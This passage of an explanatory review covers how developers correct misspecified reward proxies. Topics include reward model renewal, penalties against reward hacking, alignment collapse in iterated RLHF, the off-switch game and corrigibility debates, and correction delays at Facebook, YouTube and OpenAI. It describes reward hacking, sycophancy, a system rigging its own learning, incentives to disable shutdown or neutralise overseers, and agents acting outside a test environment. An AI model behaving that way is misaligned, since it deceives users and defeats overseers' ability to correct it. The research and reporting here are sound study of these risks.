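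Hong and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model about the same size as the reward model. With a fixed reward model, the language model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. Final accuracy was much lower, at 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. With the co-trained reward model, accuracy reached 58.05% and the training reward stayed around 0.5. A smaller Llama model ended at 20.7% with the fixed reward model and 34.9% with the co-trained one.

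However, a fixed evaluator did not always fail. Training against the rule-based program alone reached 57.55% and did not collapse. Co-training the reward model improved on this by only about half a percentage point, averaged over five benchmarks. The small gain is unsurprising because the updates contained little information about correctness beyond the program's verdicts. Renewal kept the reward model from being exploited, but a developer who already had such a program could have trained on it directly with nearly the same result.

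It is also unclear why the updates worked. The wrong answers used in the updates came from the second language model, so the reward model got no direct labels on the outputs the system used to exploit it. Rounding the co-trained reward model's scores to 0 or 1 reduced the five-benchmark average only from 58.02% to 57.86%, so finer scores are not the main explanation.

### When renewal fails without a stopping rule

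Su and colleagues also update their video reward model continually, but without anyone judging the new outputs. They change only its last layers, updating them 5 to 10 times for each update of the generator. They use an existing dataset that pairs a preferred real video with a less preferred one, and train the reward model to score the preferred video above both the other video in the pair and the generator's current video for the same prompt. Without the comparison between the two dataset videos, the reward model might learn to recognise whether footage is real rather than whether it is good.

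Renewing the reward model was not enough by itself. Dynamic degree, which reflects how many videos contain substantial movement, was 68 for the original generator. It fell to 28 after 1,000 steps with a fixed reward model. With a continually renewed one, it first rose to between 84 and 90, but later fell to between 17 and 19 as the generator came to produce nearly motionless videos. Other benchmark scores improved at the same time because successive frames of a still video are very consistent.

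Renewing the reward model succeeded here only when optimisation was also limited. Su and colleagues trace the collapse to the target score they had set. They trained the generator to reach 0.9, but the renewed reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so the target was out of reach and training kept pushing for a higher score at every step. The revised method stops pushing whenever a generated video scores as high as the real one for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of steps. This change kept dynamic degree at 69, compared with 57 for the old target after the same number of steps. Adding a term that pulls the features of generated videos towards those of real ones raised it to 87 in the main results.

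The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports different values for what appear to be the same runs. Dynamic degree for the fixed reward model at step 500 is 54 in one table and 67 in another, and the final method's score is listed in different places as 82, 85 and 87. The successful runs also lasted no more than about 200 steps after their shared starting point. One unsuccessful run improved at first, then fell from 84 to 17 within 100 steps, so longer runs are needed to show whether the final method prevents collapse or delays it.

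### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and correct its errors one by one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model with 35 billion parameters on clinical counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the answers. Every five steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may propose one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to favour. Another model checks every answer against the current list, so that

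training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered).

A penalty leaves the list when no answer in a step triggers it.

| Task and training method | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps | Fall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
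| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties raised the peak and removed about 60% of the subsequent fall in both tasks. The reward model's score was lower with the penalties, so a developer who watched only that score would have chosen the worse system.

Without penalties, some of the exploits became very common. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from nearly zero to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end of training, more than 90% of counselling replies matched at least one of the 20 patterns that the method had found in its own run.

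The method can respond only after a pattern has spread. Replies beginning with "Okay" increased at the same rate with and without the method until a penalty explicitly covered them. Sampling also limits how soon the method can respond, because each proposal uses two answers to each of 16 prompts and needs evidence from at least two prompts. If a pattern occurs independently in 2% of answers, a sample has only a 13% chance of including enough evidence, and the wait would average nearly 40 steps if the share stayed at 2%. At 10%, the chance is 84%. Catching rare but serious failures would therefore require a larger sample or a targeted search.

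Using GLM 5.2 both to propose the penalties and to grade the main benchmark results in counselling could also exaggerate the benefit there, because the model may have rewarded the absence of patterns it had proposed to penalise. A different grader, Kimi K3, found a similar fall without the penalties, from 3.85 to 3.54, so GLM 5.2's preferences do not fully explain the fall.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether a single repair of the reward model could replace the penalties. They added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons. The new pairs contrasted answers showing the known exploits with high-scoring answers free of them. When they trained a language model against the repaired reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the new exploits differed from the old ones. Letting the reward model see the language model's earlier replies in a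 conversation did not prevent the fall either.

This is good evidence against relying on a single repair, but weaker evidence about fresh human feedback. The original reward model's scores and the penalty checks, not psychologists, determined which answer in each new pair counted as better. Such pairs can remove the listed exploits, but they keep the original reward model's rankings on everything else.

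Accuracy on a fixed test set did not show how exploitable a reward model was. The repaired reward model scored 78.6% and the original 78.5%. In the Cooper experiment, the reward model that failed when it was not updated began at 89.4%, and the co-trained version stayed at about 89.7%. A fixed test set contains few of the unusual outputs that optimisation finds, so developers cannot use it to decide when to renew the evaluator. They would have to judge a fresh sample of the system's high-scoring outputs.

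### How often the evaluator needs renewing

None of these recent experiments varies the renewal interval alone in its main results, so they provide no measured correction threshold. They differ widely in how often they renew the evaluator and in where the new information comes from.

| Work | When the evaluator changes | Source of the new information |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | after 6,000 training steps | 1,000 comparisons by a larger reward model |
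| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | after each full training run | 361 to 6,241 comparisons by simulated raters |
| Hong and colleagues | every training step | a rule-based program and a second language model |
| Baldo and colleagues | up to once every 5 steps | penalties written by a language model |
| Su and colleagues | every generator step | current outputs and an existing set of preference pairs |

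None of these renewals used new judgements from people. Simulated raters apply the same standard every time and reply immediately, so the experiments leave out most of the delay τ and rater error that changes over time. Early work by Ziegler and colleagues did use human labellers during training, but it compared collecting labels continuously with collecting them in advance and did not test a range of intervals.

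The intervals in the table are also hard to compare because a training step means something different in each experiment. Divergence would be a better unit. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, with a reward model fitted to 1,000 comparisons of the original answers, the gold reward was below zero beyond about 200 nats. That gives a rough upper limit for their system, but the reward model would have to be renewed earlier, because the gold reward must have peaked before then. The limit would probably differ for a larger reward model or another task.

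Su and colleagues come closest to varying how fast the generator is optimised relative to renewal. In two of their early runs, the reward model was renewed at every step, but one generator had a learning rate 2.5 times as high as the other's and so could move further between updates. The faster generator had collapsed by step 450 and the slower one by step 750. They report no results for the slower run between steps 400 and 750, so it may have collapsed only slightly later than the faster one. Both runs failed, so frequent renewal does not compensate for a target the generator can never reach.

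Wolf and colleagues' set-up could be adapted to look for a threshold. Researchers would divide a fixed total of 24,000 training steps and 4,000 comparisons into 1, 4 or 16 rounds, with each round continuing from the last. Sixteen rounds of 250 comparisons should do better than 4 rounds of 1,000 if staleness is the main problem, but worse if 250 comparisons are too few to correct the reward model. Repeating the experiment at twice the learning rate would test the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived, in which only the product of speed and interval matters. If that condition holds, the longest safe round should be about half as long.

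## When the system influences the feedback that corrects it

Even a regularly updated evaluator learns from data that the system's behaviour has shaped. The system can also change the people who give the feedback. For example, a recommender's users may come to like the sensational posts it shows them.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changes in the data by retraining, which changes the data again.

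Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from the previous model, D(θₜ). Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the furthest that the data can move when θ moves by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best θ.
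- Smoothness, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that further retraining would leave unchanged.

Suppose a recommender forecasts how many minutes of sensational posts users want each day, and shows that many. Users want 10 minutes anyway, plus ε minutes for each minute they see. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, and retraining gives

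θₜ₊₁ = 10 + εθₜ.

The stable forecast is 10/(1 − ε), and each round multiplies the distance from it by ε.

| Round | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Distance from stable point | Forecast, ε = 1.2 | Distance from stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 72 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 53.7 | 103.7 |

The error halves each round when ε = 0.5 and grows by a fifth each round when ε = 1.2. In the second case, the forecast could hold steady only at −50 minutes, which is impossible, so it rises until something outside the equation, such as the length of the day, stops it.

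Retraining more often does not help when ε is above 1. If users adapt within a day, weekly retraining multiplies the error by 1.2 a week, while daily retraining multiplies it by 3.6. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, shorter intervals between revisions were always safer. The reverse is true here because each revision is trained on data that the last one distorted.

The condition on ε is a worst-case guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of their assumptions is violated. If the loss is linear in θ, for instance, the best θ always lies at one end of the permitted range, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever, however small ε is. Particular systems may still converge when the condition isn't met. In a simulation with 18,357 loan applicants, people could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to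 appear less risky. Every sensitivity tested was above the theoretical limit for retraining by single gradient steps, but the method still converged at low sensitivities and diverged at high ones.

Data that the model cannot influence make convergence easier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share α of the data does not respond to the model, the factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. With ε = 1.2, if a quarter of the recommender's data comes from people who never use it, the factor is 0.9, which is low enough for convergence. But if those people also want 10 minutes a day, the forecast converges to 100 minutes.

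### Why a stable model can still be misaligned

At ε = 0.5 the recommender settles at 20 minutes, where its forecast is exactly right. But it is showing people twice as many sensational posts as they would have wanted without its influence. If the intended objective is well-informed users, retraining has made the gap permanent, and the forecast error, which is zero, can't be used to detect it.

A stable model does not always have the lowest achievable loss. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a feature X that is either 1 or −1. The probability of "yes" is 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the lowest loss occurs at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these values are 0.25 and 0.33.

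For people with X = 1, the chance of "yes" is 70% if θ is zero, 75% under the stable model and 77% under the loss-minimising one. The loss-minimising model predicts slightly too high a chance, but its loss is still lower than the stable model's because it makes people more predictable. Developers who replaced blind retraining with a method that accounted for the model's influence would therefore reduce the loss partly by changing people. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two solutions are close when sensitivity is low and curvature is high, but both are solutions for the proxy rather than the intended objective.

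### How a language model shapes its next reward model

The same loop arises in iterated RLHF, because the language model's answers become the data for the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat it as a game in which the language model moves first and the reward model then fits itself to the resulting answers. They calculate how the language model would have to change to maximise its score after the reward model has responded. The result is the same as ordinary training on an effective reward,

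r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

Here r is the current score of answer y to prompt x. The vector I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when y is given slightly more weight in its training data, and ḡ is the change in those parameters that would raise the average score of the language model's answers fastest. Their product, the steering term, is therefore the effect of generating y on future scores.

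If the labels are accurate, the steering term is typically negative for an overrated answer, because labelling it teaches the reward model to score such answers lower, and typically positive for an underrated one. Standard training omits this term and so steers the language model towards overrated answers. By the time the reward model has corrected one error, the language model may be exploiting another. Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when the system exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on its answers reinforces the errors.

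They prove that a simple version of standard training settles on a poor answer. Suppose an answer is a single number y, with a true quality of 10e^(−0.3(y − 2)²), so the best answer is y = 2. The reward model is restricted to a straight line through zero, so it gives each answer a score of wy. The system maximises this score minus a penalty of 0.1y² for moving away from its starting point, so it chooses y = 5w.

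If the system starts at y = 1, it reaches the best answer and then goes past it. At y = 2, the reward model scores an answer worth 10 at only 0.8. It can fit the new label only by making its line steeper, which makes larger values of y look even better. The process stops near y = 3.96, where the score and the true quality are both about 3.1. The reward model now scores the current answer exactly right, but it would score the best answer at 1.6. Labels on a few slightly different answers would have shown that quality was falling as y rose.

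### A correction for steering

Gauthier and colleagues propose restoring the missing term, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation. Computing the term exactly is impractical for large models, so they approximate it by

−(r − U) × s,

where U is the answer's true quality and s measures how strongly training on the answer changes its own score. They multiply this by a chosen weight and add it to the score. If the weight times s is 0.5, an answer with a score of 8 and a true quality of 5 drops to 6.5, below an accurately rated answer with a score of 7.

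This version requires U, which the designers cannot normally measure. A second version estimates the error from two successive reward models. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as overrated. In the language-model experiment below, this estimate had the right sign for about 93% of candidate answers.

In a test with ten-dimensional "answers" and a small neural network as the reward model, standard training first improved and then drifted away from the best answer, while the corrected version reached it. But the corrected version used the true quality, U, in its penalty, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of foresight from the benefit of knowing U. Two simpler changes also worked. Enlarging the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past data let standard training approach the best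 answer. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. These data results agree with Wolf and colleagues' finding that reward models do better when developers keep the old comparisons. Together, the results suggest that the collapse depends on what the reward model can represent and how much past data it is trained on, as well as on the missing term.

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 500 prompts. At each step the model wrote eight answers, and the method selected one to train on. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preference labels. The trained models then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another language model compared their answers.

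| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction estimated from successive reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The evidence for the usable version, in the second row, is weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, a two-sided test would give about 0.06, and all the training used a single random seed. The stronger version sometimes won by being cautious, as when it declined to say what share of the brain people use. The frozen model's preferences measured the probability it assigned to an answer, not whether the answer was true. The comparison shows which model gave better answers, but not whether standard training collapsed.

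The case for foresight also depends on accurate labels. The system still maximises the reward model's score, but now it is the score after retraining, so an answer that misled the labeller would raise future scores and have a positive steering term. Training can raise evaluators' approval without making answers more correct. Gauthier and colleagues consider sycophancy (telling people what they seem to want to hear) an optimal strategy for a system that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

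### Learning processes that a system can bias

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues examine this incentive in a system that learns its objective while acting on it. Such a system may steer the learning towards an objective that is easier to satisfy.

For example, a household assistant asks its owner whether to work on the garden, where it could score 10, or on the accounts, where it could score 2. After a neutral question the owner is equally likely to choose either, so the assistant expects to score 6. After a leading question the owner always chooses the garden, and the assistant scores 10. It would gain from the leading question even if asking it wasted resources worth 1 point under both objectives, in which case it would knowingly do something worse for both the garden and the accounts.

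Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a safe learning process should have. The process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change the expected result of the learning. In the example, every question the assistant could ask would have to leave the odds at 50-50. The process is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the environment that the system discovers rather than creates.

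An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose the owner's true wish is equally likely to be the garden or the accounts, and the assistant can swap the recorded answer. Swapping leaves each answer with a 50% chance of being recorded, so the process is unriggable in this situation, but the record is always wrong. If the odds were 70 to 30, swapping would reverse them, and the process would be riggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent when the set of possible environments is rich enough.

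This gives the independence of feedback a more exact meaning. A recommender's long-term users are a poor source of labels if its past recommendations have shaped their tastes. A survey of people who have never used it comes closer to an uninfluenceable process, although those people may want different things than its users do.

### Why uncertainty can make a system accept correction

Even independent feedback is useless if the system prevents people from acting on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme of repeated revision assumes that the system does not do this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

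In the game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise value for the human, but it is uncertain about U.

Suppose the robot believes the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 8, because she stops the plan whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

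If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot gains from deferring only if e is below one third. If the robot becomes 98% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it gains from deferring only if the human errs less than 4% of the time. A robot that was completely certain would gain nothing from deferring, even to a human who never errs.

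If the robot's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ²S − |μ|P.

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of letting the plan proceed rises with the plan's value, and P is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of what her decision reveals about U. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the balance with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

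*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from a signal she sends. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the earlier example shows when e is above one third.

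A robot can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

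### Objections to the off-switch result

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that another source could give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. In the example with a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 6.8, but a robot that could find out U without the human could achieve 8, so it would gain by disabling the switch if doing so reduced that value by less than 1.2. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to seek information, which weakens as it learns, and the robot defers to people only while they are the best source.

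Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the result depends on the designers having correctly specified what the robot is uncertain about. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the game.) If a programming error excludes the true objective from those the robot considers possible, a press of the switch may no longer count as evidence that the plan is bad. A robot that assigns zero probability to U being negative would interpret the press as a human mistake. This objection is serious because the off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component.

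### Human override as a cost to the optimiser

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers the opposite extreme, systems that treat their objective as settled and see no corrective value in human intervention. The possibility of an override lowers such a system's expected success at nearly any goal that takes time. If a goal takes ten years and people have a 5% chance each year of stopping it for good, the system has only about a 60% chance of completing it. Reducing the chance of being stopped would help with nearly any such goal, but the system has an incentive to act only if some way of reducing it would gain more than it loses.

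Giving the system a benevolent goal removes only part of the incentive. A system that maximises human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manage the few people who can stop it. Suppose 800 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion. If welfare adds up across people and everyone has an equal share, the total would fall by only one ten-millionth if the overseers lost all of theirs. If neutralising the override recovered 1% of the goal's maximum value, and that maximum equalled total welfare, the gain would be 100,000 times the loss.

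Clark states the assumptions behind this comparison and gives no numerical estimate, because the ranges it would need are the least defended part of the argument. Clark stipulates, rather than shows, that the goal's maximum equals total welfare. The comparison also assumes that capturing the overseers harms nobody else, which is doubtful if everyone else loses protection against the system's mistakes. Most importantly, it assumes that the system expects no benefit from being overruled. If the system thought that human intervention would save 2% of the goal's value by catching its errors, giving that up to gain 1% would leave it worse off. As in the off-switch game, a system that recognises that it can make mistakes has a reason to keep the override.

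The argument also requires a system that can compare all outcomes on a single scale. Clark notes that Thornley's shutdown proposal avoids the conclusion by giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it does not rank every pair of outcomes. It is an open question whether present systems treat their objectives as settled, or represent shutdown as a loss at all, and we cannot predict their behaviour from an incentive of unknown size.

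Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong optimisation during training favours systems that resist control, because control mechanisms rule out some high-scoring courses of action. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. The mechanism is plausible where resisting control raises the training score, but they rely on theory and other people's results and do not test it themselves.

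### Whether correctable systems become more correctable

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a more hopeful argument in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system helps people stay in control of it and correct its mistakes. Christiano argued that people want this help, so a system that tries to satisfy its overseer's immediate preferences would be corrigible even if it had a poor grasp of the overseer's deeper values. It would tell the overseer about its flaws and help build a better successor. Corrigibility would then have a broad basin of attraction, a range of imperfect starting points from which the system becomes more corrigible and better aligned over time.

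The balance equation can illustrate the idea, although Christiano did not use it. Suppose that a system accepts less correction as its gap x grows, so that the correction strength is k = 0.5(1 − x/10). With a constant push of v = 0.6 and a self-reinforcing growth rate of a = 0.1, the gap changes at the rate

dx/dt = 0.6 − 0.4x + 0.05x².

This is zero at x = 2 and x = 6. A system that starts with a gap below 6 moves to a gap of 2. If it starts above 6, the gap keeps growing. If v rises above 0.8, or a rises to 0.2, the gap grows however small it is at the start. A system that people can safely correct at one level of capability may therefore stop being correctable when it becomes more capable, if its errors then compound faster.

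In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the hopeful picture. He argues that corrigibility runs against the way goal-directed reasoning works, because a system can achieve almost no goal once people have shut it down. On this view, as the system became better at reasoning, its other goals would override a slightly wrong version of corrigibility. Clark's argument supports Yudkowsky's when a system's goals are settled. Christiano would reply that his system is partly trying to keep the overseer in control, so resisting correction would defeat its purpose.

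In terms of the equation, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how quickly k falls as x moves away from zero. Christiano's argument requires that a system with a small flaw in its willingness to accept correction remain almost as correctable as one without it. If Yudkowsky is right, a small flaw can remove most of that willingness once the system is capable enough to recognise what it would lose by being corrected. Both reason about idealised agents, and neither essay measures how k changes in a trained system.

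## How long correction takes in deployed systems and institutions

Correcting Facebook's and YouTube's recommendation rules and OpenAI's chatbot has taken anywhere from five days to several years, even though the first two companies can change their rules whenever they choose and OpenAI can withdraw an update. The delay τ includes the time people take to notice a problem, the time they take to agree on a response, and the time before the response takes effect. Company records and press investigations give enough dates to separate these parts roughly.

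### Facebook's interaction score

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family, which he expected to be better for users' well-being than passive viewing. The proxy was a score for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected.

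This score is the same whether commenters are having a friendly conversation or a quarrel. A post with 100 likes and 10 significant comments earns 400 points before multipliers, 300 of them from the comments, even if every comment is an insult. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared users would leave. The score served this purpose fairly well. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

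The first signs of trouble came that same summer, when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because it had lost traffic, but Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

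In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced a related boost given to posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of users, but it did so mainly for civic and health information. This first substantial correction came about 27 months after the launch and about 21 months after the surveys, so most of the delay was in deciding what to do.

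The team responsible wanted to extend the change to other content. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A rule like this blocks any correction that materially lowers the proxy, here MSI, however much the correction improves the intended objective.

In August 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022, four and a half years after the launch, according to *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has kept updating. People in the tests reported seeing less content that they did not find valuable. But political posts made up only about 3% of what Americans saw on the platform, so the change did not affect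 most of the feed. Meta revised its approach again in January 2025, and its *Our Approach to Political Content* describes a return to treating political posts more like other posts.

### Points for anger

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. A staff member soon warned that this might favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. That year Facebook dropped a proposal to lower the angry reaction's weight, and it dropped another soon afterwards. It set the weight to zero in September 2020.

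Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not measurably change, although fear of a trade-off between the two had delayed the correction. Activity may have held steady because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. With each reaction counted as four likes, as it was from 2018, anger supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources, although it mattered a great deal for particular posts.

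Merrill and Oremus also describe a correction that was too weak. When Facebook's software identified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, still enough to put the post at the top of a feed. Getting it below an ordinary score of 300 would take 22 halvings. Lowering a post's score helps only if the post drops below its competitors in the ranking, whereas removing half the gap in the balance equation always helps.

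### YouTube after watch time

*On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company's own account, describes an earlier correction. In 2011 YouTube realised that people often clicked on videos that did not show what the title promised, so in 2012 it began to rank videos by watch time as well. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube took only about a year to make the change, but it also had a commercial reason to accept the lost views, because longer viewing gave it more room for advertisements.

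The new proxy, viewing time, also had faults. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation from 2019, describes how YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016. Employees knew that outrage attracted attention. Before leaving Google in 2016, the engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that videos just within the rules should stay on the site but not appear in recommendations. YouTube rejected the idea, then adopted much the same policy in January 2019. The company denied that it put engagement above everything else.

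Meanwhile, YouTube had begun asking viewers what they thought of videos. Arab News dates the use of survey answers in recommendations to January 2017, while a YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, that the change towards satisfaction came in 2016. Either date is at least four years after the move to watch time. Satisfaction only supplemented watch time, since maximising viewing time was still the chief goal in late 2017. YouTube had also introduced "quality watch time", but in April 2019 it was still deciding how this measure would work.

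Under one version of the satisfaction measure, viewing time counts only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks it against survey answers left out of training. This check shows whether the model can predict ratings, but not whether highly rated videos are good for people. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw add that fans rate their favourite stars generously and that organised groups can flood a video with dislikes.

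The survey answers contained no information about accuracy, so YouTube uses human evaluators to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, and another model extends their judgements to the whole site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans' viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. This figure comes from YouTube and depends on its own classification, so it excludes harmful videos that the evaluators and the model miss.

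YouTube also says that borderline videos are not especially engaging on average, and that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If this is right, fear of losing viewers is a poor reason for the delay, as it was with Facebook's angry reactions. YouTube now says its first goal is to help viewers find videos they want, and its second is to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the intended objective than clicks were, but it is still a proxy.

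In October 2017, YouTube's leaders proposed paying video makers according to engagement, even for videos that ran no advertisements. The head of Google, YouTube's parent company, rejected the plan before launch, partly because he feared it would show people more of what they already believed.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was much shorter-lived. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 to a service with 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

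Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the problem may have come from the combination.

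Before the release, several expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the trial, which was a poor check because it measured users' approval, and the model had been trained partly to win that approval.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took three days to notice the problem and about two more to complete these changes. It could act quickly because it had a working earlier version to restore and did not first have to identify exactly which reward had caused the problem. The rollback did not fix the training method, and it could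 not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their test environment to pursue a score on an evaluation. This happened from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

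### Comparing the delays

| Case | Proxy | Harm began | Noticed | Corrected | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed | MSI points | by summer 2018 | summer 2018 | partly in spring 2020; political posts worldwide in July 2022 | posts outside the corrected categories |
| Facebook's angry reactions | five likes' worth of points each | 2017 or later | suspected early, confirmed in 2019 | September 2020 | points for other reactions |
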